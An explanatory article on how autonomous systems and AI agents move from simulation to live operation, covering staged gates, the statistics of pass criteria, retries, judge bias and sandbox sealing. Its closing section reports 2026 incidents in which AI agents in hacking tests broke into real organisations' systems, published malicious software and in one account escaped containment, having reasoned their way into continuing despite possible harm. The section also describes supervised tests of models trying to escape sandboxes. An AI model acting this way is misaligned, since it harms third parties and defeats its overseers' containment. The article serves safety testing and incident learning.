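# Promotion gates for autonomous systems: how a system earns the move from simulation to live operation

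## What a promotion gate is and which stages it separates

A promotion gate is a decision point between two stages in the introduction of an autonomous system, which is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Before the gate, the system might run in a simulator, or receive real cases while people still make the decisions. After it, the system's actions move money, steer a car or change a patient's treatment. The system passes only when the evidence its owner required in advance is in place and a named person has approved the move. Trading firms, hospitals, software companies and developers of self-driving cars all use some form of promotion gate. Companies now also apply them to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can look things up, call other software and act on the results.

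A hypothetical retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month. Staff decide them now, but the retailer wants an AI agent to do it instead. Before testing begins, it fixes the definition of a serious error, the kind of failure its gate exists to prevent, as a wrong payment above $500. The staff make one serious error in every 2,000 requests, or about five a month. Their record is the baseline against which the new system is compared. If the retailer already ran an agent, the baseline could be the version now in use. The candidate is the exact version being considered for promotion, including its model, prompts, tools, settings and permissions. Rewriting the prompt creates a new candidate.

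Approval holds only for an operating domain, the set of conditions under which the system may act, such as certain cities and weather for a car, or certain customers and amounts for the refund agent. Where a failure could kill someone, developers often present the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Promotion can be reversed by demotion, which returns a system to an earlier stage or withdraws some of its permissions. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that keep online services running, calls promotion "a reversible operational decision, not a permanent property of a model".

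### The stages

Six stages recur across fields, under varying names.

| Stage | Inputs | Do actions take effect? | Who or what can stop an action | What it newly answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Artificial | Only inside the simulator | Nobody needs to | Can the candidate handle the situations its builders thought of, including rare and dangerous ones? |
| Replay | Real, recorded | No | Nobody needs to | How does it do on the mix of cases that really occurred? |
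| Shadow mode | Real, live | No | Nobody needs to; staff or the existing system act instead | Does it work on today's cases, with only the data available at the moment of decision? |
| Approval mode | Real, live | Yes, after a person approves | The approver, before each action | Are its proposals fit to act on, and what follows when someone does? |
| Limited live operation | Real, live | Yes, within caps | Automatic limits, before the action; operators, by pausing the system | What happens when nobody reviews each action first? |
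| Full live operation | Real, live | Yes, across the operating domain | Automatic limits; operators, by pausing or demoting the system | Do the results hold at full volume and over time? |

Simulation takes few resources and can't hurt anyone. The retailer can invent a customer who reports the same parcel lost three times and run the case a thousand times. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a real counterpart, the customer-service agents at Keeta, a food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. Their actions include refunds. In the paper's simulator, a refund exists only if the simulated business system has executed it, even if the agent has told the customer that the money is on its way.

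Replay runs the candidate on recorded cases, such as last year's 120,000 refund requests, so it tests the system on the real mix of cases, which a simulator cannot supply. Its weakness, as Zhao and colleagues note, is hindsight. A file from March may contain a courier's report that arrived two days after the staff decided, which gives the agent information it would lack in live work. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a framework for running prediction models inside hospital record systems, notes that developers make a similar mistake in medicine when they exclude patients from a test set by criteria that nobody could have observed at the time of the prediction, as sometimes happens.

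In shadow mode, the candidate decides each case as it arrives, without hindsight, and its decisions are logged while staff or the existing system go on acting. Its performance can differ greatly from its performance in development. *The silent trial* reports on a model for predicting obstructive hydronephrosis, a blockage that makes an infant's kidney swell. The model was measured by AUC, where 1 means that it ranks every sick patient above every healthy one and 0.5 is no better than chance. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients. The researchers found that the patients' ages and the proportion of left-sided to right-sided blockages had shifted, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of live patients. Shadow mode still can't show what the candidate's own actions would have caused,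 since nobody carries them out.

In approval mode, the agent's decisions begin to have effects. The agent proposes a refund of $620, and the payment goes out only if a member of staff accepts it. The retailer now sees how customers respond to the agent's decisions, although the outcomes it measures depend on both the agent and the approver. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) warns that at high volume, checkpoints may turn into routine approvals because people no longer have time to check.

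In limited live operation, the system acts without an approver but under caps on volume, value, place or type of action. The refund agent might settle up to 200 claims a day, each under $50. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, calls shadow mode passive because the existing controller still acts, and a live comparison active because some users get the new system. Full live operation lifts the caps, and the agent handles everything in its operating domain.

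The order of the early stages varies. The textbook puts simulator tests before replay. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, starts with replay of known failures because engineers can repeat it fastest. It also adds a stage in which the agent uses its tools inside an isolated environment. Both sources put shadow mode before any live release.

### Risk gates, capability and authority

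A promotion gate is a decision people make once per candidate and stage, whereas a blocking risk gate checks every action. The blocking risk gate sits outside the system, between a decision and its effect, and stops any action that breaks a set limit. If the refund agent may pay up to $50 and tries to pay $5,000, the blocking risk gate refuses the payment, no matter who approved the agent last month. An alert-only check would report the breach but let the payment through. The retailer needs both gates because a candidate that passed every test can still attempt an absurd payment, and a payment limit can't detect that the agent is turning down honest customers.

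A promotion gate grants a system authority, which is what its owner permits it to do, as distinct from what it is capable of doing. According to the World Economic Forum, organisations understand their agents' capability well enough but struggle to decide how much authority to give them. Its playbook uses "promotion gates" to mean the thresholds at which an agent's authority or autonomy may grow.

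How much autonomy an agent has is also a choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Approval mode corresponds roughly to the approver level, and full live operation to the observer level. The same agent with the same tools could operate at any of the five. A simple agent that runs calculations in the background all day has more autonomy than a highly capable one that must consult its user before each step. A stronger model is therefore not in itself a reason to skip a stage.

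### Where the practice comes from

Several fields developed parts of this sequence independently. In paper trading, a trader or a program places imaginary orders at real market prices and records what they would have earned. This costs nothing, but imaginary orders don't move the price as large real ones would. Developers of self-driving cars test on public roads with a safety driver behind the wheel who takes over when the car makes a mistake. Waymo and the state of California have since made staged approval a regular part of driverless operation. Software companies release a new version to a small share of users and widen the share if error rates stay normal. Engineers call this a canary release, after the birds that miners carried to detect gas.

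In medicine, a model can go through a silent trial, in which it makes predictions about current patients that clinicians do not see. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out a full sequence for a model that would help choose heart drugs. Researchers develop the model on past records, validate it on data from other places and periods, run a silent trial, study its early effects on clinicians' work, and then conduct a randomised trial against ordinary guideline-based prescribing, with surveillance afterwards. The agent ladders have nothing as strict as the randomised trial; the closest is a live comparison on part of the traffic. *DEPLOYR* justifies going this far on the grounds that what ultimately matters is how the model's use affects outcomes, which even an accuracy score from live cases does not measure.

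Actual practice is looser than such a sequence suggests. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy and monitor AI, reports that silent evaluation is not yet standardised. It cites an earlier review that found widely differing terms and no formal guidance.

### Ladders for AI agents

Similar stages now exist for AI agents. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a draft standard for recording work that people and agents share, with three modes. In shadow mode, the software records the agent's output but does not deliver it. In trial mode, output can be delivered, but someone reviews every result, which makes it close to approval mode. In production mode, the operator's policy determines which results a person reviews, often based on sampling, the agent's stated confidence or the risk of the task. Production mode therefore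 covers both limited and full live operation, and the operator decides how tight the limits are.

The draft's sample logic for moving up a mode evaluates one version of an agent over a stated period and requires a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents and no policy violations. The rates at which reviewers changed or rejected the agent's work must stay under ceilings that depend on the mode it is moving to, and people in specified roles must sign off. The abstention rate, or how often the agent declines to decide, must fall within an expected band. This is sensible because a refund agent that hands half its cases back to staff saves little work, while one that never hands any back is probably guessing at some of them.

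The CHAP draft also has a blocking check, separate from its promotion gate, that runs on every message. It checks who sent the message, whether the sender has the authority for it and whether the current mode allows it before letting the change through. CHAP leaves the promotion gate's numerical thresholds to the operator because Shahid and colleagues hold that acceptable values differ between domains.

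*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes such a gate for six agents in a registry with the states draft, approved and published. The agents built on Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku reached published. Those built on Amazon's Nova Pro stayed at approved because they had done poorly on helpfulness in longer conversations. The gate worked as designed, but the initial check used five prompts per agent, thirty in all. For the refund agent, thirty prompts would give almost no evidence about an error that staff make once in 2,000 requests.

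### Why the most important evidence comes late

On all these ladders, the most important evidence comes from live action, which the gate exists to delay. Zhao and colleagues saw the effect of this in an audit of 22 systems built on language models for running online services. Fourteen only gave advice, and six could investigate but change nothing. None operated with a person approving each action. Two acted on their own within set limits, but neither was supported by a controlled comparison of outcomes in live service. The evidence for one was a study with 20 engineers and five incidents, and the evidence for the other came from interactive benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues say that evidence becomes scarcer as systems gain authority because carrying out an action exposes the live service to the error being measured.

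A search of the wider literature found one system with such a comparison, Narya, which takes preventive action when it predicts trouble with virtual machines in a cloud service. Its developers were able to compare outcomes over fifteen months because Narya chose from a small set of actions and its results could be measured automatically. Many agents do not meet these conditions.

Jiang and colleagues found that a model can score well in simulation and still do worse with live customers. The first version of their in-house model passed 93.0% of simulated cases, yet live customers rated it 4.6 percentage points below the model it was meant to replace. After five rounds of retraining, its simulation score had risen only to 94.1%, but its customer satisfaction matched the older model's. Reviewers did find signs of the problem when they checked the same simulated conversations for mistakes, with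 a bad-case rate of 6.42% for the first version against 4.60% for the older model. But the team writes that some failures emerge only after deployment, when a model has to deal with situations that its own earlier behaviour created. Their promotion procedure therefore includes a comparison on live customers before a person gives final approval.

If the refund agent may pay out no more than $50, it cannot make a serious error, meaning a wrong payment above $500, so a clean month under that cap gives the retailer no direct evidence of how often the agent would make one. To get that evidence, the retailer has to raise the cap. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in one request in 200, ten times the staff's rate. A month of full live operation would then produce about 50 serious errors and cost more than $25,000. Giving the agent a tenth of the requests would reduce this to about five errors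 and more than $2,500, but the retailer would also have only a tenth as many live cases from which to estimate the error rate.

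## Setting the pass criteria: which failures count and how many trials are needed

Before the test starts, the retailer should decide how many requests the refund agent must handle, how many serious errors it may make, and what counts as a serious error, because all three are easy to adjust afterwards. Suppose the agent wrongly pays out $540 in the third week. Someone will point out that $540 is barely over the limit, that the customer's case was unusual, or that the test would have shown no serious errors had it ended the previous Friday. Each point may be fair, but a retailer that considers such points only after a failure will end up approving almost any agent.

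### Which failures count

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for a count of serious errors. An agent that decides 99.9% of requests correctly still gets ten in 10,000 wrong, and if all ten are payments above $500, its rate of serious errors is twice the staff's. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, warns that an average score can hide a rare catastrophe and recommends a separate limit on the frequency of catastrophes.

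*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, shows that success rates and safety-abort rates can diverge. The researchers tested each robot skill in an exam of 100 episodes and counted safety aborts separately from completed tasks. Across 25 exams they recorded 75 aborts, all for objects the robot had pushed out of the workspace or dropped below the table. When they reran four borderline skills on 300 further layouts, all four succeeded 96–97% of the time, but their abort rates ranged from essentially zero to 3–4%.

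Besides a limit on serious errors, the retailer needs a limit on how many honest customers the agent turns away, because an agent could avoid every serious error by refusing all claims above $500. In Lonkar's scheme, accepting honest customers' claims would be a protected capability, which a new version must not make noticeably worse, however much it improves elsewhere.

The retailer must also decide how to count trials and failures. Ten requests from one fraudster who has found one trick are closer to a single trial than to ten. Lonkar advises sampling by customer or session where cases are related, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives a similar warning about trials that share a setup or an operator. Some wrong payments are discovered only weeks later, when the courier's records arrive, so the retailer also needs a cut-off date after which it treats a payment as correct.

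### Choosing the threshold

If the agent has to beat the staff, the threshold is their serious-error rate, estimated at 1 in 2,000. If that estimate comes from 60 serious errors in last year's 120,000 requests, the staff's true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 1,550.

An absolute limit is based instead on how many errors the retailer can tolerate. If it can tolerate two serious errors a month, the threshold is 1 in 5,000, regardless of the staff's error rate. This suits work that nobody did before and work where the existing error rate is too high to use as a standard.

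The retailer could also require that the agent be worse than the staff by no more than a stated margin, a standard statisticians call non-inferiority. It might accept six serious errors a month instead of five because the agent answers at midnight. These allowances can add up if each new version is compared only with the last. If each of five successive versions may make one more serious error a month than its predecessor, the fifth may make ten, twice the staff's number. Lonkar therefore compares protected capabilities with a fixed reference version. Replacing the reference requires a separate test with its own margin, so the total permitted loss is always the sum of declared margins.

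### The zero-failure rule

The simplest test allows no serious errors at all. If an agent makes one with probability p on each request, and the requests are independent, its chance of getting through n requests without any is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The retailer wants an agent at the threshold to have no more than a 5% chance of passing. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

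n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1/2,000, the formula gives 5,990 requests, or about 18 days of the retailer's traffic. The absolute limit of 1 in 5,000 would take about 15,000 requests, and the looser limit of six errors a month about 5,000. For small p, the formula is close to 3/p, which is easy to calculate mentally. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to harmful answers from language models, where a 1% rate requires 299 prompts. The number depends only on the threshold and the confidence level, so a tester can calculate it before running any trials.

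The 95% confidence means that an agent exactly at the threshold would pass the test only 5% of the time, and a worse agent less often. It does not mean that an agent that passes is 95% likely to be safe.

The same rule also gives the highest failure rate that a test with no failures leaves possible, and after a short test that rate is still high. *Physical AI* calculates that it could be as high as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure, and 5.8% after 50. Even if all thirty prompts in the agent registry's initial check had passed, they would have ruled out only failure rates above 9.5%, which is 190 times the refund staff's rate of serious errors.

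### What the rule costs good systems

A strict test also rejects many systems that deserve to pass. An agent that makes one serious error in 4,000 requests has half the threshold error rate, but it has only a 22% chance of handling 5,990 requests without one. Allowing one error raises its chance of passing a little, but the retailer must then test about 9,500 requests to keep the same protection against a bad agent.

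| Test | Requests needed | Agent at the threshold passes (1 in 2,000) | Agent twice as good passes (1 in 4,000) | Agent ten times as good passes (1 in 20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No serious errors | 5,990 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| At most one | about 9,500 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| At most 12 | about 38,900 | 5% | 82% | over 99% |

To give an agent twice as good as the threshold a reasonable chance of passing, the retailer needs nearly four months of requests and has to accept up to 12 serious errors. Each error would cost more than $500 in live operation but nothing in shadow mode. The zero-failure test needs the fewest requests to keep bad agents out, and it suits an owner who expects the candidate to be far better than the threshold or who doesn't much mind rejecting a good one.

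A clean run also separates good agents from mediocre ones less sharply than it seems. An agent with half the threshold failure rate passes 22% of the time and an agent at the threshold passes 5% of the time, so a pass shifts the odds toward the better agent by a factor of only about 4.5. By the method in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shifting the odds tenfold would take about 9,200 clean requests.

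The robot exams had the same problem. Under a rule of no aborts in 100 episodes, a skill that aborts 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing, and one that aborts 3% of the time has a 5% chance. Tests on 300 further layouts confirmed two of the four borderline failures and suggested that a third had been bad luck. The fourth skill's abort rate was in a range where, according to *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, a zero-abort rule is inconclusive.

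### Driving: hundreds of millions of miles

Fatal crashes are so rare that the same formula gives a very large number of test miles. The best-known calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

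That is the easiest case, because it assumes perfect driving during the test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars were actually 20% safer than people, an 80% chance of showing it would require 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Showing a 5% improvement would require 215 billion miles. They note that a non-inferiority test would need fewer miles, if the public agreed to accept cars that might be slightly worse than people but were probably better. The human baseline also changes over time, and in 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

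Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, arrives at 844 million miles. The calculation assumes a human rate of 1.42 deaths per 100 million miles and requires the car to achieve half that rate, again with 95% confidence and no failures. This gives 422 million miles, which Perrone, the founder of a robotics company, doubles to allow for unknowns. The doubling is a choice, equivalent to demanding a quarter of the human rate instead of half, or to raising the confidence from 95% to 99.75%. One line of the derivation mistakenly requires a 95% chance of a clean run where it should allow at most 5%, which would give about 14 million miles. But Perrone's final formula is the standard one, so the 844 million figure is correct given its assumptions.

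Developers can cover far shorter distances before release. California's rules, for example, use 50,000 miles as a testing minimum. By the 3/n rule, driving that far without a crash gives an upper bound on the crash rate of 60 per million miles. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, or 3.8 including an estimate of unreported ones. A car that crashed about 16 times as often as the higher human figure would still have a 5% chance of completing the 50,000 miles without a crash, compared with more than 80% for an average human driver. The distance is enough to expose very bad systems, since a car that crashed every 10,000 miles on average would have less than a 1% chance of a clean run.

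Developers can feasibly drive enough test miles before release to assess ordinary crashes. Kalra and Paddock put the requirement for reported crashes at 1.6 million failure-free miles, which the fleet of 100 could drive in about a month. Assessing deaths, or detecting small improvements over human drivers, would take more miles than developers could drive before release.

### Can earlier evidence shorten the test?

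The zero-failure rule leaves out what the candidate's owner usually knows already from simulations, design reviews and experience with similar systems. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge as a prior, a statement of how probable each failure rate is before the test begins. But hardly anyone can honestly state a probability for every possible rate, and when a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the made-up parts of the prior.

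*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) offers a way round this called conservative Bayesian inference, which came out of work on systems such as nuclear protection. The assessor states only what they can defend, for example 90% confidence that the system meets a certain engineering goal. The method then considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

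If the retailer is 90% confident that the refund agent makes at most one serious error in 200,000 requests, a hundred times fewer than the staff, the pessimistic prior puts that 90% at 1 in 200,000. It puts the other 10% just above the threshold of 1 in 2,000, where a bad agent is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The odds that the agent is good therefore start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Each clean request multiplies them by about 1.0005, so the retailer needs about 1,510 requests instead of 5,990. With only 10% confidence at the start, the odds would begin at 1 to 9 and the test would need about 10,400 requests, more than the ordinary rule requires.

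With the same two priors, Zhao, Salako and colleagues reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 69 million in one case and raise it to 476 million in the other. So the saving depends on whether the 90% is justified. They suggest that in a car, the 90% might be based on a simple safety system that contains no machine learning and can stop the vehicle, because engineers know how to verify such systems. The retailer could perhaps argue similarly from a check in ordinary code that refuses any refund larger than the price the customer paid, but arguing from the language model itself would be much harder. Being 90% confident means expecting nine out of ten agents approved on similar grounds to be that good, and few companies have a record that could support this.

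A single failure can also eliminate the advantage. In one of the paper's examples, after one death, the conservative method requires 3.9 billion miles, while a prior that treats all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion. This is because the most pessimistic prior now places the 90% on a failure rate so close to zero that a death should almost never happen. The death makes that favourable assumption look implausible, and only a very long record without failures can make it credible again.

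Evidence from an older version or another city counts only as far as the owner can justify carrying it over. Suppose a car has driven its 69 million clean miles and the developer then updates the software. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further driving. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original requirement because the old version had the benefit of the 90% prior, whereas the new one has only a weaker assurance that it resembles the old.

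*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar ceiling when the operating domain changes. In its example, the assessor is 90% confident that the new domain is no harder than the old one. The system has completed 200 scenarios in the new domain without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old domain raises confidence in the system only from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further old-domain scenarios would add almost nothing.

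*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that a strong prior may reduce road testing to a feasible amount, but holds that every software version still needs some of its own, even after a record of steady improvement, because the latest version may break the trend. One development of the method, called confidence bootstrapping in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), ties each stage of deployment to a conservative forecast of failure-free operation. The developer keeps exposure small at first and widens it as failure-free miles accumulate. For cars, this is more realistic than collecting hundreds of millions of miles beforehand, though the public bears some of the risk while the developer gathers evidence.

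### Retries

These numbers assume one candidate and one test, but in practice a team whose agent fails will change the prompt and try again. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the threshold passes the zero-failure test 5% of the time. If the team submits ten such agents, each with a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. The team could then truthfully report that its agent had handled 5,990 requests without a serious error, even though the agent's failure rate is still at the threshold.

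Retries mostly let through borderline systems. If ten agents each had twice the threshold failure rate, the chance that at least one would pass is about 2.5%. But teams with good agents have a strong reason to retry, since an agent with half the threshold failure rate fails the test 78% of the time, and a team can't tell from a single failed test whether its agent is good or bad.

Reusing the same requests is worse. After a failure, the team rewrites the prompt to handle the request that the agent got wrong. If the team then runs the same 5,990 requests again, the agent may pass because it has improved or only because the prompt now fits those requests. After a few rounds, the result no longer reliably predicts how the agent will handle new requests. Watching the results come in and stopping when they look favorable also makes them unreliable, but is harder to notice.

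Lonkar proposes a procedure to prevent this, called Evidence-Governed Evolution, for agents that propose changes to their own prompts, memory or tools. It applies equally well to changes that people propose. The team freezes the candidate before anyone draws the test sample. The sample must be fresh, meaning that neither the team nor the agent has used it to build or tune the candidate. If a result leads to a change, the changed version needs a new sample. All candidates share one error budget, say a 5% chance of ever approving something that should have failed. Each attempt uses up part of that budget, which is never reset.

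If the retailer applied that budget to its zero-failure test, the first candidate would need about 7,000 requests without a failure and the tenth about 16,200. If the retailer could commit to at most ten attempts, a simpler plan would allow each a 0.5% chance of a false pass and test about 10,600 requests every time. Under either plan, the retailer would know in advance how many requests a retry requires.

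Lonkar also requires a check on the judge. Companies often use a language model to judge an agent's decisions, and a new version may write in a style that the model tends to score highly. The procedure therefore uses a more trusted method to mark a separate sample of the same candidate's work, such as trained reviewers who don't know which version they are looking at. It then estimates how far the everyday judge overrates the candidate and subtracts a cautious allowance for this. In a simulation with ten candidates per campaign and a judge that was far too generous, a rule without this correction approved at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, while the rule with the correction approved none.

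This protection requires large samples. With 5,000 observations in each sample, the corrected rule approved only 53–76% of the good candidates, and in one of Lonkar's planning examples the first candidate needs 84,564 observations for each measure. The protection also depends on a representative sample for the marking check. When Lonkar deliberately drew that sample from cases the judge had marked less generously than usual, the rule approved a harmful candidate in every campaign. All of these results come from statistical simulations, and Lonkar has not yet tried the procedure on a working agent. Freezing the candidate and drawing a fresh sample are still sound under any statistical method, and they take much less work than the full marking check.

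### When the result is inconclusive

A test can also end without enough evidence either way, which a simple pass or fail verdict hides. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing whether a new version of an agent has become worse, uses three verdicts. The tester calculates a range of plausible success rates from the trials. The agent passes if the whole range is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole range is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Suppose the requirement is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its trials. After 50 or even 100 trials, the range still extends below 85%, so the result is inconclusive. After 200, the range is narrow enough for the agent to pass.

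The two frameworks set different policies for inconclusive results. Bhardwaj sends them to a person, who may release the agent anyway, reasoning that teams will sometimes accept such results under human oversight. Lonkar keeps the existing version in service and permits further sampling only if the team planned it beforehand or uses a method that allows for repeated looks at the data. Bhardwaj's rule is reasonable for a wording change in a help page, but Lonkar's is safer for an agent that pays out money, since a manager with a launch date is likely to read "inconclusive" as "not failed".

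AgentAssay includes such a method, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each trial, the tester compares how well two hypotheses explain the results so far, and stops once one explains them sufficiently better than the other. The retailer could compare a serious-error rate of 1 in 4,000 with one of 1 in 2,000. An agent that made no serious errors would pass after about 11,100 requests, and each error would add about 2,800. The agent would fail if it made three errors within the first 2,000 requests. If its true rate were 1 in 4,000, the test would take about 25,000 requests on average, compared with 38,900 for the fixed test that gives it a similar chance of passing.

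Bhardwaj found a larger reduction, from 100 trials per check to 22. But every agent in those experiments succeeded throughout, so the results don't show that the test catches an agent whose success rate has dropped. Bhardwaj's suggested cap of 30 trials per scenario is meant for detecting drops of 15 percentage points or more, not rare errors.

Neither framework's guarantees hold after the operating domain changes. Lonkar's apply only to the mix of cases that the team declared before the test. Bhardwaj's calculations assume independent trials with a constant chance of success, and that assumption can fail even in the same domain if the supplier updates the model during the test. Suppose that 4% of the retailer's refund requests are for more than $500. The 5,990 test requests would then include about 240 of these, mostly for coats and shoes. If the retailer starts to sell sofas, it may receive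 240 such requests in a week, involving delivery damage and missing parts that the agent has never had to judge. It will then need a new test sample that includes them.

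## Sealing the test environment so that no action takes effect

The refund agent may have to handle 5,990 requests before the retailer knows whether it makes too many serious errors. Those errors should cost no money in simulation. But the agent sends a payment service the same command whether the customer is real or invented, so the test is a simulation only if that command goes to a service that cannot pay anyone.

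Engineers call an isolated test environment a sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes software for building sandboxes. In the setup described in AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, when a model uses a tool, for example to run code, testers execute that action inside the sandbox, which limits what the action can reach. The model only produces text, and the tools turn that text into actions, so testers have to isolate the tools.

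### What the seal consists of

| Part of the seal | In the refund agent's test | How the retailer checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials | The agent holds keys that only the test systems accept | Present the test keys to the live payment service, which must refuse them |
| Stand-ins for tools that write or pay | A dummy payment service records each refund but moves no money | Order a one-cent refund to the retailer's own account and confirm that no money arrives |
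| Closed outbound network | The sandbox can reach the language model and nothing else outside | Request a page from a web server the retailer owns and confirm that the server received nothing |
| Separate data stores | The agent works on a database of invented customers | Write a marked record and search the live database for it |
| Live monitoring | A program outside the agent watches its traffic and can end the run | Make a forbidden attempt on purpose and time how long the run takes to stop |

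A stand-in accepts the same commands as the real tool and returns the same kinds of reply. The retailer needs one for every tool that changes anything, including easily overlooked ones such as customer emails and courier bookings. Even a tool that seems only to read data can leave a trace. A credit check, for instance, may appear on the customer's credit file.

Test keys protect the retailer's money even if someone leaves the network open, because the live payment service will reject them. Only the closed network protects other people, because an agent with an open connection can write to strangers, open accounts or attack a badly protected website without any of the retailer's keys.

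Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets a default for tests of hacking ability: no internet access, one outside connection, to the model being tested, and the keys for that connection kept outside the sandbox. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, allows network access where an agent needs it, but recommends a strict list of permitted destinations and a monitored gateway. It also recommends infrastructure that testers use once and then discard. For the retailer, discarding the infrastructure also helps keep the trials independent, which the zero-failure rule assumes. They would not be independent if the agent could leave a note in a customer file and find it in a later run.

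### Proving the seal before the first run

A settings page that shows the network as closed is weak evidence that the sandbox is sealed, because the setting may not apply to the machine the agent runs on. The retailer should have an engineer work from inside the sandbox, with exactly the tools and credentials the agent will have, and try to reach systems outside it. Each attempt should target something the retailer owns, such as a bank account, mailbox or web server, so that if one succeeds, the worst result is a one-cent payment to itself.

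The engineer has to check the receiving end of each attempt, because an error message inside the sandbox shows only that no reply came back, and the email may have been sent anyway. The engineer should also repeat the attempts from an ordinary office computer with live credentials, where they ought to succeed. If the one-cent refund fails there too, perhaps because of a mistyped account number, its failure in the sandbox doesn't show that the seal works.

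Engineers try only the escape routes they can think of, so Anthropic asks its testing partners to have the model itself review the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape. People closely supervise this test, which runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and they instruct the model to stop and report if it escapes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) also recommends testing the emergency shutdown and giving agents short-lived credentials that can be quickly revoked.

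Any change can reopen the seal, including a new tool, a new key, a different network rule or a supplier's update. Anthropic wants partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. The retailer could put the engineer's attempts into a script that runs at the start of each test and blocks the agent from launching if any of them succeeds. The full search for escape routes takes longer, so the retailer might repeat it only when the tools, the network or the model changes.

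### The incidents of 2026: a connection left open by mistake

In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had acted on real systems during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, an agent had to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block such work because they wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

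Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people were lumping together different failures. OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, Anthropic's tests had an accidental connection to the internet, and AISI had granted access on purpose. Meta also disclosed an accidental connection, after which its model exploited a weakness at another company.

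*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents, spanning six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one case they reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and in another a model published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

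Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner whose test environments it was using. Neither company had known the connection was open. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). Axios later corrected the article to say that the environment had been online all along and that, by Anthropic's account, the models had not escaped.

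An agent's good behaviour is poor evidence that its test environment is sealed. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who watched a thousand typical runs would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. A single page request from inside the affected environments could have revealed the open connection.

In August, Anthropic said that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused its cyber evaluations and built an automatic monitor. The monitor blocks attempts to leave the environment before they run, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved high-risk internal tests into stronger isolation and asked outside testers to commit to its new practices. Internal and external tests have since resumed.

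In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to seven runs. The first search had missed this incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, passed 9.2 million of them to a model for closer review, and found no other case of similar severity.

Anthropic also revised its account of the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, partly because the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. But it still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. METR, an independent organisation that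 evaluates AI, has agreed to investigate.

### Access granted on purpose

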